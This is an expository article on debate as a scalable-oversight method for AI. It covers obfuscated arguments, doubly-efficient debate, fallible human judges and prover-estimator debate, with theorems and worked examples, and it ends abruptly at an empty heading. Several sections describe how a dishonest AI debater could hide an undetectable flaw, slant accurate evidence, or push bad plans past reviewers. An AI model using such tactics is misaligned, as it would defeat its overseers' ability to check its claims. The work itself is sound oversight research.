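Honest debaters often can't find the false claim in an opponent's argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They wanted judges who reasoned well but couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they chose people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

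Researchers running debates between people changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. They added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the time of an earlier statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. Because the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in place of a copy. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length.

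None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has many steps, very few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

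The judge then has no good rule for deciding. If an argument wins whenever the opponent can't find a flaw, the judge accepts false conclusions, so the protocol isn't sound. If an argument loses whenever the opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere, the judge also rejects many true conclusions, so the protocol isn't complete.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. Length did not, because honest arguments were long too. In two honest arguments they compared, about thirty claims covered less than half of each argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A judge also could not reject every argument that differs from the way the debater reached the answer, because an expert may have solved the problem by intuition and then have to build a quite different argument for a layperson.

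They concluded that a dishonest debater could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates are good evidence that the problem arises between people, but they don't show how often it would arise between AI systems.

### How to hide a flaw without knowing where it is

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for arguing dishonestly. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends it with further subclaims chosen in the same way.

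They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that 8,633 is prime. She picks a digit of π that nobody can feasibly compute and makes two claims:

1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, 8,633 is prime.

Together these claims imply her conclusion, but exactly one of them is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. The false claim is the first if the digit is odd and the second if it is even. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) Bob knows that 8,633 isn't prime, but he can't tell which claim to attack.

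Whichever claim he chooses, Alice can split it in the same way, using another digit. Each extra level doubles the number of claims at the bottom of the argument, and exactly one of them is still false. After twenty levels there are 1,048,576 claims. The debate follows only one path, so Alice makes twenty splits and never has to write all the claims down.

A judge would probably wonder what π has to do with prime numbers. A more convincing argument needs subclaims that are relevant to the question and just as hard to settle.

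### The primality example

Factoring provides such subclaims. A computer can discover that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, 2¹² is 4,096, which is 13 × 315 + 1. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5.

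The Miller–Rabin test uses a stricter version of this idea, with randomly chosen numbers in place of 2. A composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a million. The test is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers can be so hard that the widely used RSA encryption system depends on nobody being able to do it.

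Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors. He picks an interval, Alice divides it further, and they repeat this until the judge can check whether a single number divides N. It almost certainly doesn't, so Alice appears to be right.

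If Alice divides each interval in two, the debate takes about a thousand rounds, and Bob's chance of finding a factor by guessing is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice can do this even though she can't factor N either and knows from the Miller–Rabin test that her conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could present the test's result and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice could reply that one of his steps must be wrong, although she can't say which. But the proof is short enough for a judge to check in full, and the judge might see that finding a mistake in it should be much easier than factoring N. Alice's failure to find one would then count against her. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest sides.

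### Why a modest multiplier doesn't help

Suppose an argument has a million steps and exactly one of them is wrong. If Bob checks a thousand steps at random, he finds the flaw once in a thousand tries. With a budget ten times larger, he finds it once in a hundred tries. He would have to check half a million steps to have an even chance of finding it.

Alice's work grows much more slowly than Bob's. In the simplest case, each split takes her one unit of work, each check takes Bob one unit, and he can do no better than check the final claims one by one.

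| Levels of splitting | Final claims | Chance that 1,000 checks find the false one | Final claims per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% | about 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 52,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | about 36 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | about 27 billion |

The last column is roughly the multiplier Bob would need to be sure of finding the flaw. Each additional level adds one unit to Alice's work but doubles Bob's search, so no constant k is large enough for every argument.

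The problem doesn't require many levels, either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds a second oracle to the usual model. One oracle represents human judgement, and the other represents what the debaters can work out. Either oracle may answer "I don't know". Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and she could expand each into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can judge. Writing out every smaller step would take a million steps. In a two-level debate, she writes the 1,000 main steps and expands only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000.

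If neither debater can answer the questions behind the main steps, Alice may give 1,000 answers of which one is wrong. To find it, Bob has to expand every main step, which takes a million steps to her 2,000, or 500 times as many. With 10,000 main steps of 10,000 smaller steps each, he needs 5,000 times as many steps as she does. The post uses the factoring example to show that Alice can produce such answers with little computation.

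Random checks are more likely to find a flaw when more steps are wrong. If 1,000 of the million steps were wrong, 1,000 random checks would find at least one about 63% of the time, and if 10,000 were wrong, they would almost always find one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or if its conclusion would be false only if many steps were wrong.

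Factoring may also be an unusually bad case, because a search that hasn't yet found a factor has almost nothing to show. A reply in the comments on the 2024 post gives the example of a request for the best possible answer to some question. Alice may offer the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can usually win this kind of debate if he has more resources. One could even give each side the larger budget in turn and see whether the winner changes. A modest k could therefore be useful for many ordinary questions.

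### Attempts to expose the liar

Irving and colleagues already knew that the debaters had to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. They suggested using the same network for both, and letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier in the debate. They expected this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. But in an obfuscated argument, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so Bob can't learn its location from her activations. He might learn that she doesn't believe her own conclusion, but he had already worked that out.

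The 2024 post considers letting Bob test Alice with a problem he made himself. In the primality debate, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims to know it and gets it wrong. This works only if Alice can't distinguish his problem from the ones in the real debate.

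For some problems, Bob can't make a suitable test. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a string in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. If the task is to find a string that produces a particular kind of output, Bob can't create an example with a known solution without doing the same hard search as everyone else. A commenter also pointed out that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's problem and the original were about equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to state that assumption usefully.

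### What the problem refutes and what it leaves open

Obfuscated arguments show that an honest debater cannot always win a recursive debate if its budget is only equal to or slightly larger than its dishonest opponent's. The factoring version depends on factoring being as hard as it appears, which nobody has proved. But anyone who wanted to rely on equal budgets would need to explain why AI debaters will never meet questions that allow such arguments.

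Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show a judge that an enormous argument was sound by guiding the judge through small parts of it. They now think that if the honest debater is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that debater has the resources to verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, in which a prover supplies one proof of polynomial length and a verifier who can toss coins checks it. If there is enough computation to check every step, both sides can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for mistakes.

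This leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more claims than they could support with an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check. An AI system that has learned good intuitions from its training data would have the same difficulty. A reply in the comments explains that iterated amplification has a similar problem. A question may break down into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the overseer can't always tell a bad breakdown from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

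Christiano's target for idealised overseers is still open. The perfect optimiser in max-HCH, or the one that supplies HCH's advice, would produce a factor of N, and a single division would then refute Alice's claim. A limited Bob doesn't have enough computing power to find that factor. Debaters with real limits need different rules, such as requiring them to write out the whole argument or allowing the opponent to answer with probabilities.

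## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest side that can afford to win

If a debater has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, an honest opponent with limited computing power can always find a false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this idea into theorems. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, even when the dishonest debater can use unlimited computation.

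The main example is a language model that drafts laws and contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A lawyer can't read an entire bill for every training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him great power. The legislators who voted for these laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him. The hope is that an equally skilled opponent would have pointed to the few phrases that mattered.

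### Pointing to one wrong step

The task is a set of instructions, some of which require human judgement. Suppose carrying them out takes T steps. Alice claims the result is "yes", and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it. This takes at most one question to a person.
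4. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

For example, the instructions might be to read each of the 5,000 clauses in a contract, count those that expose the client to unlimited liability, and answer "yes" if there are none. If Alice leaves such a clause out of her count, Bob points to it and a lawyer reads that one clause. If she judges every clause correctly but makes a mistake in the addition, Bob points to the mistake and the judge can check it without a lawyer.

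Bob finds the wrong step by carrying out the instructions himself and looking for the first place where his results differ from Alice's. He can do this because both debaters can predict how a person would answer every question, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater could answer the questions behind the steps. Extra computation doesn't help Alice defend a wrong answer, since any record that leads to one contains at least one wrong step.

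### What the honest side pays

For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The logarithm comes from keeping track of the current position in the computation, which takes about log T bits. For a task of a trillion steps, log₂ T is about 40, so the honest debater needs about 40 trillion steps, times a constant.

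This budget depends on the task, not on the opponent. Bob needs the same 40 trillion steps whether Alice spends 10¹² steps on her deception or 10³⁰. Christiano's target requires the overseer to have k times the budget of the system it oversees, whereas here an honest debater can win with a tiny fraction of its opponent's budget. As in the original debate, though, the honest debater wins only the verdict on one question, which isn't epistemic dominance.

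The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to a person. To keep it this low, the judge must be able to read selected parts of Alice's record, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow cross-examination. With language models, this only means asking a debater again with the earlier messages removed. Without cross-examination, Alice and Bob can use the halving method from the original PSPACE theorem. The honest debater's time stays the same, but the judge's time becomes proportional to S log T, where S is the memory the task requires.

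The count of human judgements includes only the questions that the judge puts to people, not the debaters' predictions of human answers. After training, the system runs the debate without any people and accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The method also works when Alice has to propose a plan and then argue that it will succeed. T then covers checking the plan and the argument for it. The theorem assumes the honest debater already has a good plan, much as Christiano's second target assumes HCH already has its advice, so the bound doesn't include the time needed to find one. The method needs two debaters because the classic theorems about a single prover fail when some steps are human judgements that nobody can write down as a program.

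### When people disagree

Because people often give different answers to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second version in which a person answers "yes" with some probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice says the probability that a person would see a clear methodological flaw in a particular study is 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares the share who see a flaw with 3/4.

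If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw a "yes" or "no" with the stated probability and move on. To keep the draw fair, each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The answer is "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33, so the answer is "yes". As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't influence the result. So Alice can't claim that a hundred coin tosses in a row came up heads, as she could in the original debate.

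Alice might still cheat by a tiny amount at every step. Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers approve all 1,000 of its clauses, and they approve each with probability 0.999, so the contract passes with probability 0.37. If she reports 0.9995 for every clause, that probability rises to 0.61, although each report is off by only 0.0005.

The theorem deals with this by limiting how sensitive the task is to such errors. Write O for the actual human answers, O′ for any other set of answers, and M for the instructions. The computation is K-Lipschitz if, for every O′ and every input,

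|P(M says "yes" with O) − P(M says "yes" with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

where the difference on a question is the difference in the probability of "yes". In the contract example, K is more than 600. If the contract instead passed whenever reviewers approved a majority of the clauses, and they approved each with probability 0.9, K would be less than 3.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
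|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Varying answers, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

All entries omit constant factors. When answers vary, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The judge does less work than a full review only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The number of human judgements is constant only if K is constant.

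The constants are also enormous. To settle one disputed step, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. That is about 20 million human judgements with K = 1, and about 2 billion with K = 10. With K = 1 and a million steps, the honest debater samples about 80 million predicted answers at every step. A more careful proof could probably reduce these numbers, but measuring a probability to within 1/K by asking people takes on the order of K² answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, in the proof assistant Lean, so the result is very reliable as mathematics. However, the protocol as written would require far too many judgements and samples to run.

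### The whole argument has to exist

T is the length of an argument in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether such an argument always exists. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so rewriting the system's reasoning in steps a person could judge should make it at most polynomially longer.

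But a polynomial slowdown can make a method impractical, as with the review that took 32 years because it needed the square of the system's computation. In the post's hypothetical example, a language model reaches an answer in a few steps using heuristics it learned in training, but a human-checkable argument for that answer is about as long as the model's entire training data. The honest debater would have to produce that whole argument. Expanding only the part that Bob disputes would take much less computation, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

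This is a large concession, because a developer would most like to oversee the conclusions that a system reaches by methods people don't share, and those may have no argument of feasible length that a human could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also concede that assuming debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

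### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, and still always reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit computes the answer, and each of its gates combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output is wrong. If there are about a million gates (2²⁰), naming one takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the output Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. In general, log₂(size) + 3 bits are enough.

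The debaters can take over the judge's own work in the same way. If a debate ends with a long calculation by the judge, Alice writes out that calculation gate by gate and Bob points to a mistake. The judge in a PSPACE debate does a polynomial amount of work, so the number of bits the judge reads grows only with log n, where n is the length of the input.

The converse also holds if PSPACE is given polynomial-length advice, as Karp and Lipton defined it. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can look at only about nᵃ different places across all possible debates. The judge's rules therefore fit in a table of polynomial length, which can serve as the advice. So the problems that need only O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with such advice.

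If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge needs at least about log₂ n queries, because the judge must be able to reach each bit. For a million-bit input, that is about 20 queries. A judge who uses randomness and may err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The assumption is harmless for the million-gate circuit, since each debater needs only about a million steps to write out and check the gates. But for PSPACE in general, the honest debater needs exponential computation, as in the original proposal. It remains open whether debaters with limited computing power can keep the number of bits logarithmic, and what happens when some steps depend on human values. Even a small number of bits can require a lot of human work, because a person may have to read several pages to judge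 a single step.

### Slips

In all these theorems, the human answers are correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "fallible in many ways". In practice, the judge would often be a model trained on a limited sample of human judgements, which adds more errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the judge were wrong about a limited set of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, lists "good human input" as an explicit assumption.

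Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer who questions a single AI system and sometimes slips, for example by misreading a time on a schedule when tired. If a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the reviewer performs the check correctly with probability at least c whatever the AI says, then the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The reviewer multiplies these bounds together after each passed check and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen level δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers. If the AI is honest and answers each question adequately with probability at least a, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the checks, provided there is time for enough checks to reach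 δ.

In their matrix example, one full recalculation has a 93.8% chance of containing no slips. A false result could therefore be accepted 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target. Five small tests that take the same total effort reduce this to 3.3% and still accept a true result at least 91% of the time. But if the full recalculation were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

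More checks can also make a review worse. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each time and makes a mistake on one check in ten. To get the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, the reviewer needs 332 passed checks. But the probability of making 332 checks without a mistake is less than one in a trillion, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee that the reviewer will accept a schedule with no faults. Better tools or clearer records would help this reviewer more than extra time.

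Debate is less vulnerable to slips, because the judge checks only one step and can ask several people about it. If eleven people each independently have a 10% chance of slipping, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

### Mistakes that people share

Asking more people doesn't help if they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers overlook a certain kind of backdoor. Asking 20 million of them would only give the judge a very precise estimate of that percentage. A debater who wants to win will predict the majority's answer, whether or not it is true.

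The protocol therefore finds the verdict that these people would reach if they had time to judge every step. Their mistakes could make that verdict wrong, and a larger budget would still bring the result closer to it. The condition on K gives some protection against small errors. If K is 3 and every answer's probability is off by at most 0.02, the probability of the final "yes" is off by less than 0.06. But the condition doesn't help with a question that most people get badly wrong.

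A larger budget can even do harm when Alice chooses the plan, because a wider search is more likely to find a bad plan that reviewers would approve. Bob can't win against such a plan, because the judge would accept every step he might point to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research. It argues that optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

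In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats the problem as one of designing instructions. He writes H for the people who answer questions and M for the procedure that consults them, and the developer has to show that M(H) is safe. M can deal with random variation by asking enough people. Systematic errors depend on choices that don't involve computing power, such as when M consults people, whether they hear counterarguments and how they are trained.

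Computation also cannot always replace a judge's knowledge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. They also reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed, and concluded that the human evaluators' knowledge of things the models didn't know probably contributed to the good results. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

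### Accurate reports that carry a hidden message

A debater may also influence the judge without causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. If all her evidence is true, Bob has nothing to refute, however much computing power he has.

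The paper proves a narrower result about the version of debate with varying human answers. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a tiny amount Δ if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is less than 1/(16d) and both debaters sample enough answers, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation really outputs "yes". If no step is nearly certain either way, the information that the debate reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a substantial share of all there is to reveal. With K = 1, the largest permitted Δ is about 0.0004, and the information becomes substantial after roughly 6 million steps.

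The proposed remedy lets Bob object to a persistent bias over the last W steps, as well as to a single wrong report. If Alice shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps. A larger budget for the judge helps, but catching a shift half as large takes a window four times as long, and smaller shifts always remain possible.

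The theorem shows that a debate with a correct verdict can carry extra information, but not that the judge would notice the information or draw a false conclusion from it. The paper's concern about misleading presentation rests on other evidence, including recent work in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims. The proposed remedy wouldn't prevent that kind of influence, because it compares Alice's probabilities with human answers and doesn't test whether she chooses true evidence fairly.

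## Prover-estimator debate: an explicit multiplier for the opponent

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only by having a debater write out its whole argument. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can expand just one part at a time. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong, about as well as Alice could herself, which is easier than finding the flaw in her argument.

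Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the protocol in June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and corrected its main theorem in a July 2026 revision. The theorem puts an explicit limit on how much larger Bob's computing budget has to be than Alice's. The overseer with the larger budget is therefore Bob, the opposing AI, while the human judge still answers only one small question per debate.

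### Two rounds of the protocol

Suppose Alice, the prover, claims that a code change won't slow down a service. The claim counts as true if at least two of three benchmarks show no slowdown, and a benchmark shows no slowdown if at least two of its three runs look normal. A person can judge a run from its graph. All nine runs look normal, so Alice is right. But Bob, the estimator, dishonestly gives her claim a probability of only 0.2.

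1. A random draw turns Bob's 0.2 into a "yes" or a "no". Alice receives 1/8 if the draw agrees with her answer, so on average she gets 0.025.
2. Alice says that 0.2 is too low and splits the claim into the three benchmarks. Bob gives a probability to every combination of results. Alice receives 1/4 of the difference between the probability that these imply for the whole claim and Bob's earlier 0.2. Bob can avoid this loss by staying consistent, but then he has to give the benchmarks low probabilities too. The best he can do is about 0.47 for each.
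3. Alice picks a benchmark, says that 0.47 is too low, and splits it into its three runs. She now receives 1/2 of any inconsistency. To avoid the loss, Bob has to give each run about 0.64.
4. Alice picks a run and says that 0.64 is too low. The judge looks at the graph, which is normal, and Alice receives the full difference of 0.36.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If she gets the direction of an error wrong, she loses and he gains. The table shows her average total, depending on when Bob stops lying.

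| When Bob starts giving correct probabilities | Alice's average total |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.125 |
| After the first split | 0.225 |
| After the second split | 0.292 |
| Never | 0.381 |

Bob does best by being honest from the start. A lie saves him something at the first step, but the rewards double at every step, so he loses more later than he saved.

### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

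The protocol also has to work when Alice is the dishonest one and obfuscates. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that explains the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, probably full of bugs that even its author couldn't locate.

Suppose Alice splits such a function into 20 blocks and claims that every block is correct. Both debaters know that exactly one is wrong, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick the faulty block and would fail 19 times out of 20. Now he can give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each block 0.95. These numbers are consistent because he knows one block is wrong and considers each equally likely to be the faulty one.

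Alice has to pick a block and say that 0.95 is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.05 in the 19 cases out of 20 where the block is correct and loses 0.95 in the one where it is flawed, for an average of zero. If she says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero, so she can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate either.

If Alice did know that a particular block was correct, she could pick it every time and gain 0.05 without risk. So Bob's probabilities have to reflect everything Alice can tell about the individual blocks, not just the average error rate. This is why he needs to be larger than she is.

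### Stability

In the benchmark example, an error of 0.8 about the whole claim forced Bob to make an error of at least 0.53 about some benchmark and at least 0.36 about some run. The error shrank by less than a factor of two at each split, while the rewards doubled. If the error could shrink faster, Bob might be able to lie about the whole claim with very little penalty.

A condition called ρ-stability prevents this. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε. The rewards then have to grow by a factor of ρ at every step.

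Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug, where ρ is 4. This would be the value if, for instance, a drug counts as effective when more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. To move the conclusion's probability by 0.2, Bob can claim a 20% chance that a random 15 of the 60 are wrong. Each study would then be wrong with probability 0.2 × 15/60, or 0.05, so an error of 0.05 in each subclaim produces an error of 0.2 in the conclusion, which is four times as large.

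| Rule | Studies in favour | Studies that must be wrong to change the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 90 | 46 | 1 | 46 |
| More than half of 90 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| More than half of 90 | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| More than half of 90 | 90 | 45 | 2 |
| All 90 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

For rules other than a vote, one can find ρ by giving each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights. In the third row, each of the 60 studies gets a weight of 1/15. Complexity theorists call this number fractional block sensitivity.

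An honest Alice needs a stable argument, but the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, Bob may be able to keep the reward from her. In that case training won't teach her to give the right answer, but it still won't reward her for giving a false one. A developer can detect the problem because Alice's average reward after training will be below a threshold known in advance.

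### The error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly. It assumed that Bob's probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones, was off by less than ε whatever those answers were. It then required the probability of the main claim to be off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors would shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. The 2025 post likewise suggests that if Bob gives each subclaim 90%, he should give the main claim something like 95%.

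A dishonest Bob can instead make errors that occur together. Suppose three true subclaims are put to a majority vote, and Bob considers each one false with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the vote goes wrong 2.8% of the time. If Bob instead says there is a 15% chance that exactly two of the three are false, with each pair equally likely, he still gives each subclaim a 0.1 probability of being false, but the vote goes wrong 15% of the time. The old definition excludes this case, because once Bob has called the first subclaim false, his probability for the second is far from the truth.

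The July 2026 revision, which adds Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen as authors, corrects the definition. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability and allows the errors to occur in any combination, so ρ can no longer be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change. The honest reward in the theorem now depends on ρ and the number of rounds instead of the length of the question. One factor in the limit on Bob's size also rose from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split.

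### How the proof builds Bob

To make Bob's probabilities reflect what Alice can tell, the proof uses a notion from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Write x for a question together with the subclaims that Alice's argument raises, g(x) for the correct answers, and h(x) for Bob's probabilities. A test f takes x, a list of answers z and Bob's probabilities, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every allowed test,

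|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from g(x) − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x)| < δ.

Both averages are taken over the questions that come up. The allowed tests are small programs that may call Alice. In other words, someone with roughly Alice's abilities, given a list of answers, can hardly tell whether they are correct or drawn at random from Bob's probabilities.

The proof constructs such probabilities step by step:

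1. Bob starts by giving the same probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers.
2. If some test still distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, he shifts them slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
3. He rescales the result so that it is again a set of probabilities, and returns to step 2.
4. When no test succeeds, he stops.

In the giant-function example, Bob would start by giving every block an even chance of being correct. A test that counts correct blocks would get a higher count from the true labels than from labels drawn using Bob's probabilities, so his probabilities would rise towards 0.95. If Alice can tell that blocks which handle dates are more often wrong, a test that calls her would detect that too, and the next shift would lower the probabilities for those blocks.

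This is online gradient descent. Its known error bound implies that Bob needs at most about 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, regardless of Alice's size. The finished Bob is a circuit that applies all the corrections in turn, calling Alice wherever a test calls her.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because every correction compares Bob's probabilities with the right answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof uses the construction only to show that a Bob of limited size exists, and the protocol relies on training to find him.

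### The theorem

Let d be the number of rounds, q the number of subclaims in each split, n the length of a question, and L(x) the correct answer to question x. The theorem has two parts.

Suppose that on nearly all questions Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Then by being honest she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on each such question, however large Bob is.

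Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0 there is a Bob, a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that may query Alice at each gate, for whom

E[Alice's reward] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where A(x) is Alice's answer and the average runs over the questions. Her reward is thus close to what her accuracy earns her. Suppose η is 0.1/ρ^(d+1). An Alice who answers 80% of the questions correctly can then earn at most 0.9/ρ^(d+1), which is less than the honest strategy would have earned. An Alice who is right 95% of the time might earn just as much as an honest one, so a smaller η is necessary to discourage rarer lies.

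### The multiplier in numbers

In one example, Alice repeatedly cuts a long transcript in half, claiming each time that both halves are correct. Here q is 2, and ρ is also 2 because one wrong half makes the claim false. The example has 10 rounds, questions 1,000 bits long, and η = 0.1/2¹¹. The table gives the limit on Bob's size, calculated from the formula while ignoring the constants hidden by the O.

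| Factor | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | A test may call Alice once for each subclaim | 2 |
| 2^(3q) | Bob handles every combination of answers, in the corrections and in his output | 64 |
| n | A test has to read the question and the subclaims | 1,000 |
| d² | The permitted error η is divided over 2d + 1 places, and the cost depends on its square | 100 |
| 1/η² | Smaller errors require more corrections | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
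| Product | | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

If Alice takes N steps to answer a call, Bob needs at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ × N steps. This resembles Christiano's target, in which a budget of kn beats a budget of n, in that the multiplier stays the same however large Alice is. But the multiplier depends on the length of the questions and the depth of the argument, and Bob's advantage is limited to winning a debate on average.

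The multiplier is enormous. The transcript has 1,024 steps. If a call to Alice takes 10¹² operations, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run her through the transcript in about a second. The largest Bob the theorem allows would need about 170,000 years on the same machine.

### When the extra computation pays

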